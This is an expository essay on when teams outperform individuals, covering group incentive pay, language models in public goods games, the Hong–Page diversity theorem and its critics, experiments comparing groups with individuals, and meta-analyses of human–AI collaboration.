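Many companies use group pay despite the theory. Nalbantian and Schotter count 490,000 profit-sharing plans in the United States in 1991. Most of the field studies they review found that group incentives raised productivity, though they consider many of the studies' methods weak.

*Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity* (Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, 2003) follows a garment plant in Napa, California, as it moved from individual to team pay between 1995 and 1997. The plant, run by the clothing company Koret, had paid its sewers individual piece rates, a fixed amount for each piece of work they finished. Each sewer did one operation on a bundle of garments and passed the bundle on. Under the new system, teams of about six or seven sewed garments together and split a group piece rate equally. Volunteers formed the first teams.

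In the four-person model, a sewer who moved from individual pay to a team of seven would cut her effort to a seventh, but at Koret productivity rose by 14% on average. The earliest teams gained the most, and the gain shrank as more sewers joined. The most productive sewers tended to join first, although many of them earned less because equal shares averaged their output with that of slower colleagues. They seem to have valued something about teamwork besides the pay, as agents in a hedonic game do.

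Teams with a wider mix of abilities were also more productive than teams of similar members with the same average ability. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this is because slower sewers can learn from faster ones, and because a fast sewer who could earn more elsewhere is in a good position to insist on a high pace when the team settles on one.

### Why output rose

Holmström's theorem assumes that team members can't see one another's effort. Garment workers who sew side by side can see when a colleague slows down, and they can complain to her or refuse to work with her. This monitoring costs the company little, because the workers are already there and lose money when a teammate slacks.

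The model also leaves out anything the team can do that its members can't do separately. A sewer on an individual piece rate has no financial reason to help a neighbour who is falling behind or to show her a quicker method. Holmström and Paul Milgrom later studied this weakness of individual rewards, and the Academy cites a field experiment in Chinese factories where a piece-rate bonus raised output but lowered quality. At Koret, the larger gain in the early teams fits the view that the sewers who volunteered had collaborative skills that individual pay had left unused.

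Hamilton and colleagues used the plant's records to compare each team with its members' output before they joined, so the 14% gain isn't just a result of good sewers moving into teams. But the volunteers may have been the people who benefit most from teamwork, and the shrinking gain suggests that they were. A manager who ordered a whole plant into teams at once should probably expect a smaller gain than the early teams achieved. The plant also reorganised the work when it changed the pay, so the 14% can't be credited to group pay alone.

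Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, removed the selection by randomly assigning people doing real tasks to equal sharing, piece rates or winner-takes-all pay. Equal sharing led to higher productivity than winner-takes-all and about the same as piece rates. This is a much smaller success than Koret's, but it still contradicts the prediction of free riding. Freeman and colleagues attribute the higher output under equal sharing to the less able workers, who may have felt guilty about benefiting from the others' work. Participants still generally preferred piece rates, but liked equal sharing more when the team had to meet a threshold.

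### Language models and the common pool

Economists study free riding with the public goods game, the simplest form of equal sharing. Each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by some factor and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing.

The multiplier determines how tempting it is to keep a token rather than give it. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), for example, uses groups of three models and multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. At 1.1, a model that gives a token loses 0.63 tokens, while the group as a whole gains only 0.1. At 2.9, the model loses 0.03 and the group gains 1.9.

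In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds with a multiplier of 1.6 and 20 new tokens each per round. At the start of every round, each agent chose between two groups, one of which let members use a separate allowance of tokens to reward or punish each other afterwards. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed. The agents couldn't talk, and the prompt didn't tell them what to aim for.

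The models marked with an asterisk are reasoning models, which their developers trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort* | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |
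| o3-mini, medium effort* | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort* | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| o1-preview* | 9.2 | 44% | 51% |
| o1-mini* | 5.4 | 24% | 69% |

People in the 2006 experiment that this one adapts gave 18.3 on average. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models worse at cooperating. Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one, and o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the difference may reflect how one company trained its models. o3-mini's average contribution rose when it reasoned for longer. The rows for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. The prompt also set no goal, so a model that assumed it should maximise its own tokens played the game correctly.

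The option to punish raises Alchian and Demsetz's problem again, because the enforcer spends tokens on cooperation that benefits everybody. People in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while all the models rewarded more often than they punished. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 that the punisher spends and 3 that the other agent loses, so models that did punish could end up worse off. At high effort, o3-mini earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

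These models date from early 2025 or before. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) uses somewhat newer ones, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, along with DeepSeek-V3, in 108 games of ten agents and ten rounds. The games differ in whether the agents' behaviour is public, whether they know when the game will end, and whether none, one or two of the ten are "anchor" agents. The multiplier is 3, so an agent gets back 0.3 of each token it gives and earns the most in any single round by giving nothing.

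But the agents start with 10 tokens and decide each round what fraction of their current wealth to contribute, which changes the incentives. If all ten always give everything, their wealth triples every round and each finishes with about 590,000 tokens. If one agent never contributes while the other nine always give everything, it finishes with about 327,000. That is more than the other nine get, but far less than it would have had by contributing, because its own tokens would have helped the pool grow. The best selfish plan against such partners is to give everything for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which brings about 728,000. An agent that doesn't know which round is the last can't follow this plan. Low contributions early in such a game are a mistake even for an agent that cares only about itself.

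## Diverse solvers against the best solvers: the Hong–Page model

Even when every member works as hard as possible towards the same goal, somebody still has to choose the team. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that choosing the people who do best alone can be a mistake. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and wants 20 of them to solve a hard problem together. They argue that, under certain conditions, 20 randomly chosen applicants will do better than the 20 top scorers.

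Hong and Page's summary, "diversity trumps ability", became a slogan. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that people had cited the result to support policies in engineering and medical research, and in a US Supreme Court brief about diversity in the armed forces. By diversity, Hong and Page mean differences in how people think about a problem and search for answers. They find it plausible that these differences correlate with differences of race, gender or age, but their model includes only differences in how people search.

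### A ring of eight points

Hong and Page arrange the possible solutions in a ring and give each a random value. A solver is a short list of step sizes. It checks the solution that lies its first step ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries the next step from its current position, and repeats the list until none of its steps leads to a higher value.

A ring of eight points is small enough to work by hand. After point 8 comes point 1 again.

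| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 40 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 60 |

Suppose each solver has two step sizes between 1 and 3. The solver (1, 2) starts at point 7, worth 50. It looks one point ahead, finds 60 and moves to point 8. From there, the points one and two ahead are worth 40 and 20, so it is stuck. The solver (2, 3) can't move from point 7. But if it takes over at point 8, it can jump three points to 70 and another three to 80, the highest value on the ring.

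From this start, the two solvers get 60 and 50 alone, so a perfect selector choosing between their separate answers would get 60. The relay gets 80, so here interaction produces an answer that neither solver found alone.

The next table gives each solver's average result over all eight starting points, and the points where it gets stuck short of the top.

| Solver | Average alone | Gets stuck at |
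|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 75 | point 1 |
| (3, 1) | 75 | point 1 |
| (1, 2) | 71.25 | points 3 and 8 |
| (2, 1) | 70 | points 3 and 8 |
| (2, 3) | 68.75 | point 7 |
| (3, 2) | 68.75 | point 7 |

The two best solvers have the same steps in a different order. Both get stuck at point 1, so as a team they still average 75. Two solvers with different pairs of steps have all three steps between them, and from every point except 6 at least one of those steps leads to a higher value. Such a team always reaches 80, even when its members are (2, 1) and (3, 2), who are among the weakest alone. Twelve of the fifteen possible pairs cover all three steps, so a random pair averages about 78.

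A solver's value depends on who else is on the team. To a team that already has (1, 3), the joint best solver (3, 1) adds nothing and the joint worst adds 5. Hong and Page conclude that test scores and college grades may be worse predictors of someone's contribution than how differently that person thinks.

### Two thousand points

In the main simulation, the ring has 2,000 points with random values between 0 and 100. Each solver has three different step sizes from 1 to 12, and their order matters, which gives 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 solvers. Hong and Page scored every solver alone, then formed one team from the ten best and another from ten random ones. In each team, the first solver searches until it is stuck, the next starts from there, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find a higher value.

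In one typical run, the best of the 1,320 solvers scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 alone and scored 93.2 as a team. The ten random solvers averaged 85.6 alone, 1.5 points lower, but scored 94.7 as a team. Working in relay added 9.1 points for the random team and 6.1 for the team of the best solvers.

The averages over 50 runs show the same pattern.

| Teams | Score of the best | Score of the random | Diversity of the best | Diversity of the random |
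|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 members, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 members, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 members, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The diversity figure measures how often two solvers' numbers differ at the same position. The gap narrows with twenty members because a larger group of top solvers is bound to be more varied.

Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment with teams of nine on 1,000 rings, and the random team won on 97.6% of them. They also list the nine best solvers for each of ten rings. On one ring, all nine had the steps 4 and 12, and four of them combined 4, 5 and 12 in different orders. Together, the nine used only five of the twelve possible steps, whereas nine random solvers would use about eleven on average.

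These results are reliable, but the margin is about two points out of 100. The individual scores are also within three points of each other, so picking the best solvers could not have helped much. A random team would compare less well if some people in the pool were very bad at the problem.

### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page offer a theorem to explain the simulation, about a pool of solvers and a finite set of possible solutions. Stated informally, its assumptions are the following.

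- All solvers agree on the value of each solution, and one solution is the best.
- A solver never moves to a worse solution, and starting it again where it stopped changes nothing.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- From any solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
- A team stops only where all its members are stuck.

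Hong and Page then draw solvers from the pool at random, and the same solver can come up many times. They compare a randomly drawn team with a team of the same size made up of the top performers from a separate, much larger draw. They prove that, with probability one, there are sizes for the team and the larger draw at which the random team does better.

Abigail Thompson (2014) explains the proof with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* The pool contains six solvers, one for each face, and number 1 is the best. The random team comes from fifty rolls. The chance that any face is missing is less than one in a thousand, so this team almost certainly includes all six solvers, who together always find the best solution. The other team is the best fifty from 10,000 rolls. Number 1 comes up about 1,667 times, so this team is fifty copies of number 1. Fifty copies get stuck where one does, and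 no single solver always succeeds, so the random team does better.

The small ring meets these assumptions if (1, 3) and (3, 1) count as copies of one solver, since they stop at the same point from every start. On this ring, a large random team scores 80, while a team of copies of the best solver scores 75 regardless of its size.

The Hong–Page theorem follows almost immediately from assuming that the pool as a whole can always make progress and that the team of the best solvers consists of copies that add nothing to one another. Thompson describes the theorem as little more than the observation that a group that always succeeds does better than an individual who sometimes fails.

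### Removing an assumption

The theorem fails if two solutions can have the same value, and Hong and Page didn't rule this out. In Thompson's counterexample, the values are 1, 2, 2 and 3. One solver moves from the first 2 to the second and another moves back, so somebody can always move but nobody reaches a higher value. As Thompson says, this is easy to repair by requiring that no two solutions have the same value. Grim and colleagues note that Page had already added a sufficient condition in a 2007 book.

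The assumption of a single best solver matters more. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how to construct cases without one. For example, suppose four solutions are worth 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. One solver can only move from the third to the fourth. Another moves from the first or second to the third and stops. Each averages 0.625 over the four starting points. Together they always reach the best solution, so no other team can beat them. The top two performers here get stuck in different places, a situation that the assumption of a single best solver excludes.

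The copies are also hard to interpret. Thompson points out that ten copies of one algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall, while ten people would divide the walls between them. An employer also can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, so she concludes that the theorem has no implications for hiring. Hong and Page do say that identical top performers are an artefact of their simplified version, and that in a more general version the best solvers become similar but not identical.

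Romaniega adds that the assumptions imply an implausibly strong conclusion. Under them, a large enough random team beats the best solver, always finds the best possible solution, and agrees on it unanimously. Anyone who finds this absurd for real committees has reason to doubt the assumptions.

In an example with four solutions worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, Romaniega also wrongly claims that a team without the best solver can't outperform it. The best solver averages 0.75, and the other two average 0.69 each. But one of the two can move from the first solution to the second and the other from the second to the third, so together they average 0.81. The weaker pairs on the small ring also outperform the best solver without including it.

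### Does the theorem explain the simulation?

Thompson's other main objection is that the simulation breaks the theorem's assumptions. On a ring of 2,000 points, a solver with steps up to 12 can improve on the second-highest point only if the highest point lies within the next twelve places, which happens about 0.6% of the time. So on nearly every ring, all 1,320 solvers get stuck at the second-highest point. The random team also often stops short of the highest point, since it scores 94.53 rather than close to 100.

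So the simulation is separate evidence, and Grim and colleagues treat it as the main result. Thompson reproduced the result but attributes it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve an algorithm. To test this, she built teams with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams, which suggests that diversity didn't cause the original result.

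Hong and Page measure diversity by comparing solvers position by position. They give (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as an example of maximum difference, even though both solvers have the same three steps and get stuck at exactly the same points. Grim and colleagues instead counted how many of the available steps a team's members had between them. Teams they built to cover as many steps as possible clearly outperformed random ones. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (Singer, 2019) also defends diversity as the explanation and attributes Thompson's conclusion to how she measured diversity. The defenders have the stronger argument on this point, since a random team does well because it usually covers most of the steps.

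Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, goes further and calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant. That seems too strong, because the missing condition about equal values was a real gap, and the gap between the theorem and the simulation remains.

Thompson also notes that the best way to search the ring is to check every point. This raises the problem of equal budgets again, because Hong and Page don't count how much a team searches. On the small ring, one solver with all three steps would always reach 80. A team is useful in the model because each solver has only a few methods and can't learn new ones. Hong and Page acknowledge that they left out learning and communication, and that solvers who could learn would have a reason to acquire varied methods.

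### Problems on which experts win

On a ring of random values, a point's neighbours don't help predict its value. In many real problems, though, a slightly better design often lies close to another improvement. Grim and colleagues built smoother rings by setting random values at only some points and joining them with straight lines. With a smoothing factor of 5, for example, the random values are five points apart on average.

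With steps up to 12, the random team beat the nine best solvers only when the smoothing factor was below about 4. Above that, the best solvers had a small but consistent advantage. With a factor of 6, they averaged 0.760 and the random team 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Smoothing also makes solvers' success more consistent from one ring to the next. On random rings, a solver's score on one ring barely predicts its score on another, so Grim and colleagues suggest calling the top performers there the "luckiest". On smoother rings, the same kinds of solver keep winning. From a smoothing factor of 4 upwards, nearly all the best solvers have a step of 1, which climbs a slope one point at a time, and a step of 12, which can jump across a valley. Their success is much closer to expertise, since an expert should also do well on the next problem of the same type.

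Two changes favour the random team again. The first is allowing longer steps, which creates more methods to cover. With a smoothing factor of 8, the random team wins once steps can go up to 24, and in general it wins when the longest step is at least about three times the factor. The second is replacing the relay with a tournament, in which everyone searches from the same point and the best result becomes the next starting point. The tournament discards poor results after every round, whereas in a relay a poor early result affects every later search.

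The political theorist Hélène Landemore had used the theorem to argue that democracies can make better decisions than experts would. In the conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) answer the charge that the theorem is trivial. They argue that all theorems follow from their premises, and that this one still surprises people who expect the best individuals to form the best group. This reply to Thompson and Romaniega is only partly convincing, because they also object that the premises make the best solvers identical to one another, and real experts aren't.

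Landemore and Sakai reviewed eight simulation studies of later models. All eight found that diverse teams beat teams of the best solvers on unpredictable problems when the model used the standard ring or a close variant. On highly predictable problems, the best solvers usually won when team members worked in relay. The eight studies are not fully independent, because four come from an overlapping group of authors around Grim and Singer, and a fifth builds on Singer's version. One study also tested a model in which solvers change strings of binary digits, and there the best solvers could win even on an unpredictable problem.

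In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability but conclude that Hong–Page models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does. In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) still thinks critics have been wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

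In practice, a team can usually mix top scorers with randomly chosen members. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) studied such mixtures in *Diversity and Democracy*. According to Landemore and Sakai, on fairly predictable problems the best relay teams had one or two random members out of nine, and the best tournament teams were about half random.

### Getting stuck in different places

Despite the criticism, the model still supports the modest claim that a team can improve on its best member when its members get stuck in different places, so that one can continue where another stops. Different backgrounds or a high diversity score won't help if everyone gets stuck in the same places, and neither will adding able people who all learned the same method.

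The members must also recognise a better answer. Hong and Page assume this by letting every solver read the true value of every point. In the small ring, (1, 2) climbed from point 7 to point 8, worth 60. If (2, 3) wrongly believes that point 8 is worth 90, it stops searching, and the team stays at 60 although one of its members had the steps that lead to 80. In Torrance's air crews, a member sometimes had the right answer and the crew still rejected it. How often a team gains from its differences therefore depends on the task and on whether its members can judge each other's suggestions, which only experiments with real groups can measure.

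## People in groups against people alone: twenty tasks compared

People lose time and ideas when they work together, and the Hong–Page model leaves this out. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner named this "process loss", the amount by which a group falls short of its potential. Four people who could pull 400 kg together but pull only 320 kg have a process loss of 80 kg.

On this account, a group can reach its potential but never exceed it, so on a problem with one right answer it should at most tie with its best member. Most experiments support this. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) summarizes earlier research as showing that groups often outperform their average member but rarely their best one.

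### Why brainstorming groups have fewer ideas

Brainstorming is the standard example of process loss, because only one person can talk at a time. Six people brainstorming aloud for ten minutes share ten minutes of speaking time, while six people writing in separate rooms have sixty minutes of writing time in total.

Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, mention two more causes. People who expect others to judge them offer fewer and less creative ideas, and people in larger groups are more tempted to free ride. A group could avoid most of the waiting by having everyone write ideas down before the discussion starts, but its members would then be working separately on the part of the job that groups do badly.

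Psychologists compare a brainstorming group's output with the combined output of the same number of people working alone. A group of six could therefore have twice as many ideas as its most productive member would have alone and still have far fewer than six people working separately.

### Cracking a code

Some of the clearest exceptions to Steiner's account come from a puzzle that the psychologist Patrick Laughlin used. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a secret order. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum in letters and the experimenter gives the answer, also in letters. The solver then guesses what one letter stands for, and the experimenter says whether the guess is right. The solver tries to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

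Suppose the solver asks for A + B and the answer is CD. Two different digits add up to 17 at most, so C must be 1. On the next trial, the solver asks for the sum of all ten letters. The digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so if the answer is EA, then E is 4 and A is 5. Since 5 + B = 1D, B must be 6, 7, 8 or 9. It can't be 6 or 9, because D would then be 1 or 4, which are already taken by C and E, so B is 7 or 8. The solver guesses that B is 8, and either reply settles both B and D. Two trials have revealed five of the ten letters. Someone who keeps adding two letters at a time will usually learn less from each trial.

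In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin and colleagues gave two of these problems to 760 students, who worked alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex sums. Groups of five did no better than groups of three. Pairs did only as well as the better of two people working alone.

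Even a perfect selector could do no better than the best of three separate attempts at a puzzle, so the larger groups must have gained something from working together. Wiley and Jensen found the same pattern in another experiment with 90 students, who had ten trials to solve one puzzle. The averages count a failure as 11 trials.

| | One person | Pair | Group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number taking part | 30 | 15 | 10 |
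| Average trials needed | 9.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| Best of as many separate people | – | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Repeated a sum they had already tried | 60% | 53% | 20% |

The last row suggests that groups of three were better at noticing when a sum would give them no new information, although the difference falls just short of statistical significance with so few groups. In another study, Wiley and Jensen had seen pairs of students passively accept each other's statements. They suspect that a third person makes disagreement more likely, and that the group then has to argue from evidence. Groups of three also did well when only one member was good at mathematics, while pairs with one such member did no better than people working alone. That comparison involves only four groups of three and nine pairs.

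The puzzle suits groups because it is high in demonstrability, meaning that people can easily tell whether reasoning is correct once someone has proposed it. When one member explains why C must be 1, the others can check the argument and accept it.

Counting trials also favours groups, because it leaves out the time they spend discussing each sum. Three people who solved the puzzle in 6.7 trials may have taken longer than one person who needed 8.5.

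### Assigning students to rooms

Almaatouq and colleagues measured time as well as quality. Their participants assigned imaginary students to dormitory rooms. Each student was worth a set number of points in each room, and the aim was to score as many points as possible while obeying rules about who could live near whom. A simple problem had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers ranked the problems by how long a computer program took to find the best assignment, so the ranking didn't depend on anyone's opinion of their difficulty.

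1,200 people each solved five problems alone. 828 of them came back for five more, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups of three. Group members communicated by text chat and could move different students at the same time. Everyone had at most ten minutes per problem.

The researchers used three measures: the score as a percentage of the highest possible score, the time taken, and efficiency (score divided by time). They compared each group with one of three people who had worked separately. They chose that person in four ways, either at random or by who had earlier scored highest, finished fastest or been most efficient. Laughlin's comparison was harder on the groups because it used whoever turned out to do best on the puzzle itself. A manager can't know in advance who that will be but can look at past results.

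Groups scored higher than a random person at every level of complexity, but slightly lower than the person with the highest earlier score. On simple problems, working in a group saved no time. On the most complex ones, groups were faster than a random person and as fast as the person who had been fastest before. Groups were considerably less efficient than the selected individuals on simple problems but more efficient than any of them on the most complex ones.

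The efficiency result depends on how the researchers defined efficiency. Most scores were between 80% and 100%, while times ranged from one minute to ten, so efficiency mostly measures speed. It also counts elapsed time rather than total working time, so three people who finish in four minutes count as faster than one person who takes six, even though they use twice as much working time.

The researchers also timed the stages of the work. Groups found their first solution sooner than individuals at every level of complexity, and on complex problems they also reached their best solution sooner. But they always spent longer than individuals trying worse solutions afterward and agreeing to submit. Groups therefore lost about the same amount of time to working together on every problem, while the benefit grew with complexity, which explains why they overtook individuals only on the harder problems.

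Some of the process loss looks avoidable. About 14% of the time, groups failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with about 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest saving the best solution automatically and giving one member the right to end the discussion. Groups tried more solutions and searched more widely, but they would not have outscored the best individuals even if everybody had submitted their best solution. The researchers could not explain why.

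*Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment with the same kind of problem, found the opposite effect of complexity. Groups of three scored 100% on simple problems and 90% on complex ones, while individuals scored 94% on both. The groups talked by video while one member shared a screen, so they probably couldn't divide the work as the earlier groups had.

However, this result is weak evidence against the earlier one. The 42 people who worked together formed only 14 groups, seven for each level of complexity, and the analysis treats group members as independent. The difference on complex problems was not statistically significant. Nederhand and colleagues didn't measure time, where the earlier groups had their advantage, and their complex problems had only eight students and eight rules.

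### Turning 102 tasks into numbers

An experiment on one puzzle can't show in general when groups do better than people alone. Combining results from different experiments is difficult because researchers classify tasks in incompatible ways. Psychologist Joseph McGrath's influential classification groups crosswords with algebra questions because both have right answers, while another separates them because a crossword clue leaves doubt about which word fits.

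*The Task Space* found 15 such classifications, took 24 questions from five of them, and scored every task on every question. The questions include whether a task mostly takes physical effort, whether members can usefully work on separate parts, and whether others would accept a correct answer once somebody explained it.

The researchers collected 102 tasks from published studies and rated each one on 24 questions. Online workers who had passed a test answered 23 of the questions, mostly with yes or no, and the researchers answered the last one themselves. About 23 workers answered each of their questions for each task, and the score is the average of their answers. For example, if 18 out of 24 workers say that a task has a verifiable answer, it scores 0.75. Each task then becomes a row of 24 numbers between 0 and 1, and a program can calculate how similar two tasks are the way it calculates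 the distance between two points on a map.

The researchers chose 20 varied tasks and ran them in three waves of ten, five and five. They picked the tasks in the first two waves partly at random and partly by hand, to build on earlier research about groups. They set the last five aside to test their predictions.

Researchers randomly assigned 1,231 people to work alone (193 people), in groups of three (134 groups) or in groups of six (106 groups). Each person or group did five of the twenty tasks, with a practice round for each task followed by rounds at low, medium and high complexity. In the word-building task, for example, harder versions had fewer valid words to find. The twenty tasks, three complexity levels and three group sizes made 180 conditions, with 5,972 results in total, or about 33 per condition.

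### From three times worse to 60% better

Each group was compared with the same number of people working separately. Groups beat a randomly chosen one of those people on 19 of the 20 tasks but beat the best of them on only five. The groups' results ranged from three times worse than the best person's to 60% better.

Groups beat the best individual at building words from letters and on a task called Recall Association. Unscrambling words was also among their best tasks. They beat the average person but not the best on a typing task and the room-assignment task. They did poorly at moral reasoning, at hitting targets in the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, and at judging which way a cloud of dots was moving.

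Groups outperformed individuals on the word-building task but did worse than individuals on Whac-a-Mole, so the conclusion of a single-task study would have depended on which task it used. Greater complexity also favored groups on some tasks but not others. As room-assignment problems became more complex, groups did better relative to the average individual, as in the 2021 experiment. On harder versions of Whac-a-Mole, groups did worse relative to individuals.

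The usual categories don't explain the differences either. McGrath's classification puts building words and writing advertisements in the same category, since both involve producing ideas, but of the two, groups beat the best individual only at building words. The results varied almost as much within McGrath's categories as overall.

The result on creative tasks seems to conflict with the brainstorming research. Groups asked to think of ways to sort food into categories produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. They succeeded by the standard of *The Task Space*, which compares a group with its best individual, but failed by the standard of brainstorming research, which compares it with the same people working separately. To match those people, a group would need up to three or six times as many ideas as the best individual, depending on its size. The real requirement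 is lower, because not everyone is as productive as the best person and separate people often have the same idea. Whether a group is worth forming depends on whether the alternative is to hire one good person or to hire all the members and have them work separately.

### Predicting the result for a new task

The researchers used the 24 numbers to predict how groups would do on new tasks. Their model, a form of linear regression, adds up weighted features to predict the ratio of a group's result to the individual's. It can also weight pairs of features, and it shrinks weights that do little to improve the predictions. The researchers fitted it to the first 15 tasks and tested it on the last five.

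The table shows the typical size of the model's error (technically, the root mean squared error).

| Prediction based on | Group against the best person | Group against a random person |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 features | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Only the features from McGrath's classification | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| McGrath's categories | 0.37 | 0.77 |

Predictions based on a task's McGrath category were no better than predicting the average of the first 15 tasks every time. The full model's squared error was about 43% lower than that of the categories, but its errors were still large. If it predicts that a group will match the best individual, a typical error would put the group 28% ahead or 28% behind. The model is therefore useful for ruling out tasks where groups do very badly, but not for deciding close cases.

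To find out which features mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. To see whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction, they also used a method based on the Shapley value, which treats the features as members of a team and the prediction as what the team earns.

The most useful feature for predicting how groups compare with individuals was whether a task has a correct answer that people can verify. This feature combines seven of the original questions, and shuffling it increased the prediction error by about 20% for comparisons with the best individual and about 15% for comparisons with a random one. Shuffling the next most useful feature, how much creativity the task requires, increased the error by just over 10%. Groups did better relative to individuals when a task had a verifiable answer, required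 more creativity, or let members work on separate parts, and worse when nobody could be sure that a solution was right.

The features work together, which helps explain the result for building words and writing advertisements. Both tasks are creative, but everyone can see whether a string of letters is an English word, while people can argue for a long time about whether an advertisement is appealing. Members building words can each produce as many as possible without discussing them. The finding also fits Laughlin's puzzle, where members could check each other's reasoning.

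The evidence for particular features is weaker than these figures may suggest. The experiment has nearly 6,000 results, but each task has the same 24 feature scores at every level of complexity and group size, so the model had only 15 different sets of scores to learn from. The researchers also did not vary the features one at a time, and tasks with verifiable answers may tend to have other properties that help groups.

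The experiment also had only five test tasks. The researchers estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the results of those tasks, which shows how much the results vary but not how different they might have been with five other tasks. All the tasks were short laboratory exercises that needed little training. A team that works together for a year has time to learn who is good at what, and this experiment can't show how much that helps.

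### When one member is an AI system

The distinction between beating the average member and beating the best one also matters when a person works with an AI system. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis that combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

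An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a doctor gets 75 of 100 diagnoses right and an AI system gets 90. The doctor sees the AI's answers and overrules 14 of them, correcting four mistakes but replacing ten right answers with wrong ones. Together they get 84 right, which is better than the doctor alone and worse than the AI alone. To do better than the AI, the doctor has to correct more mistakes than they introduce.

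The 2024 results fit this explanation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better than the AI, people and AI together beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. People who are better at a task may also be better at recognising when the AI's advice is wrong. The paper also notes that most of the 2024 evidence concerns programs that sort cases into categories, and that the experiments predate today's strongest language models.

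Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by late October 2026 had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis, but the pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

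Combining a person with an AI improved more on the person alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, as expected, because the person then has more to gain from its advice. As AI systems improve, they will be stronger than people on more tasks, and the relevant comparison for the combination will be the AI working alone. Combinations also tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, much as human groups had an advantage on tasks they could divide.

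The comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked their agents' work on only about 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so most of the studies probably used weaker models than those available in late 2026.

People might also do better if they could learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that the typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants this feedback during the task.

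When an AI explained its advice but people never learned the right answers, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both explanations and right answers, the pair did better by 0.3, although the uncertainty range includes zero. An explanation can make wrong advice sound convincing, and someone who never learns the right answer has no way to discover that the advice was wrong. The estimate for explanations with right answers is based on only 24 results, and no experiment in the set randomly varied whether people learned the right answers, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways.

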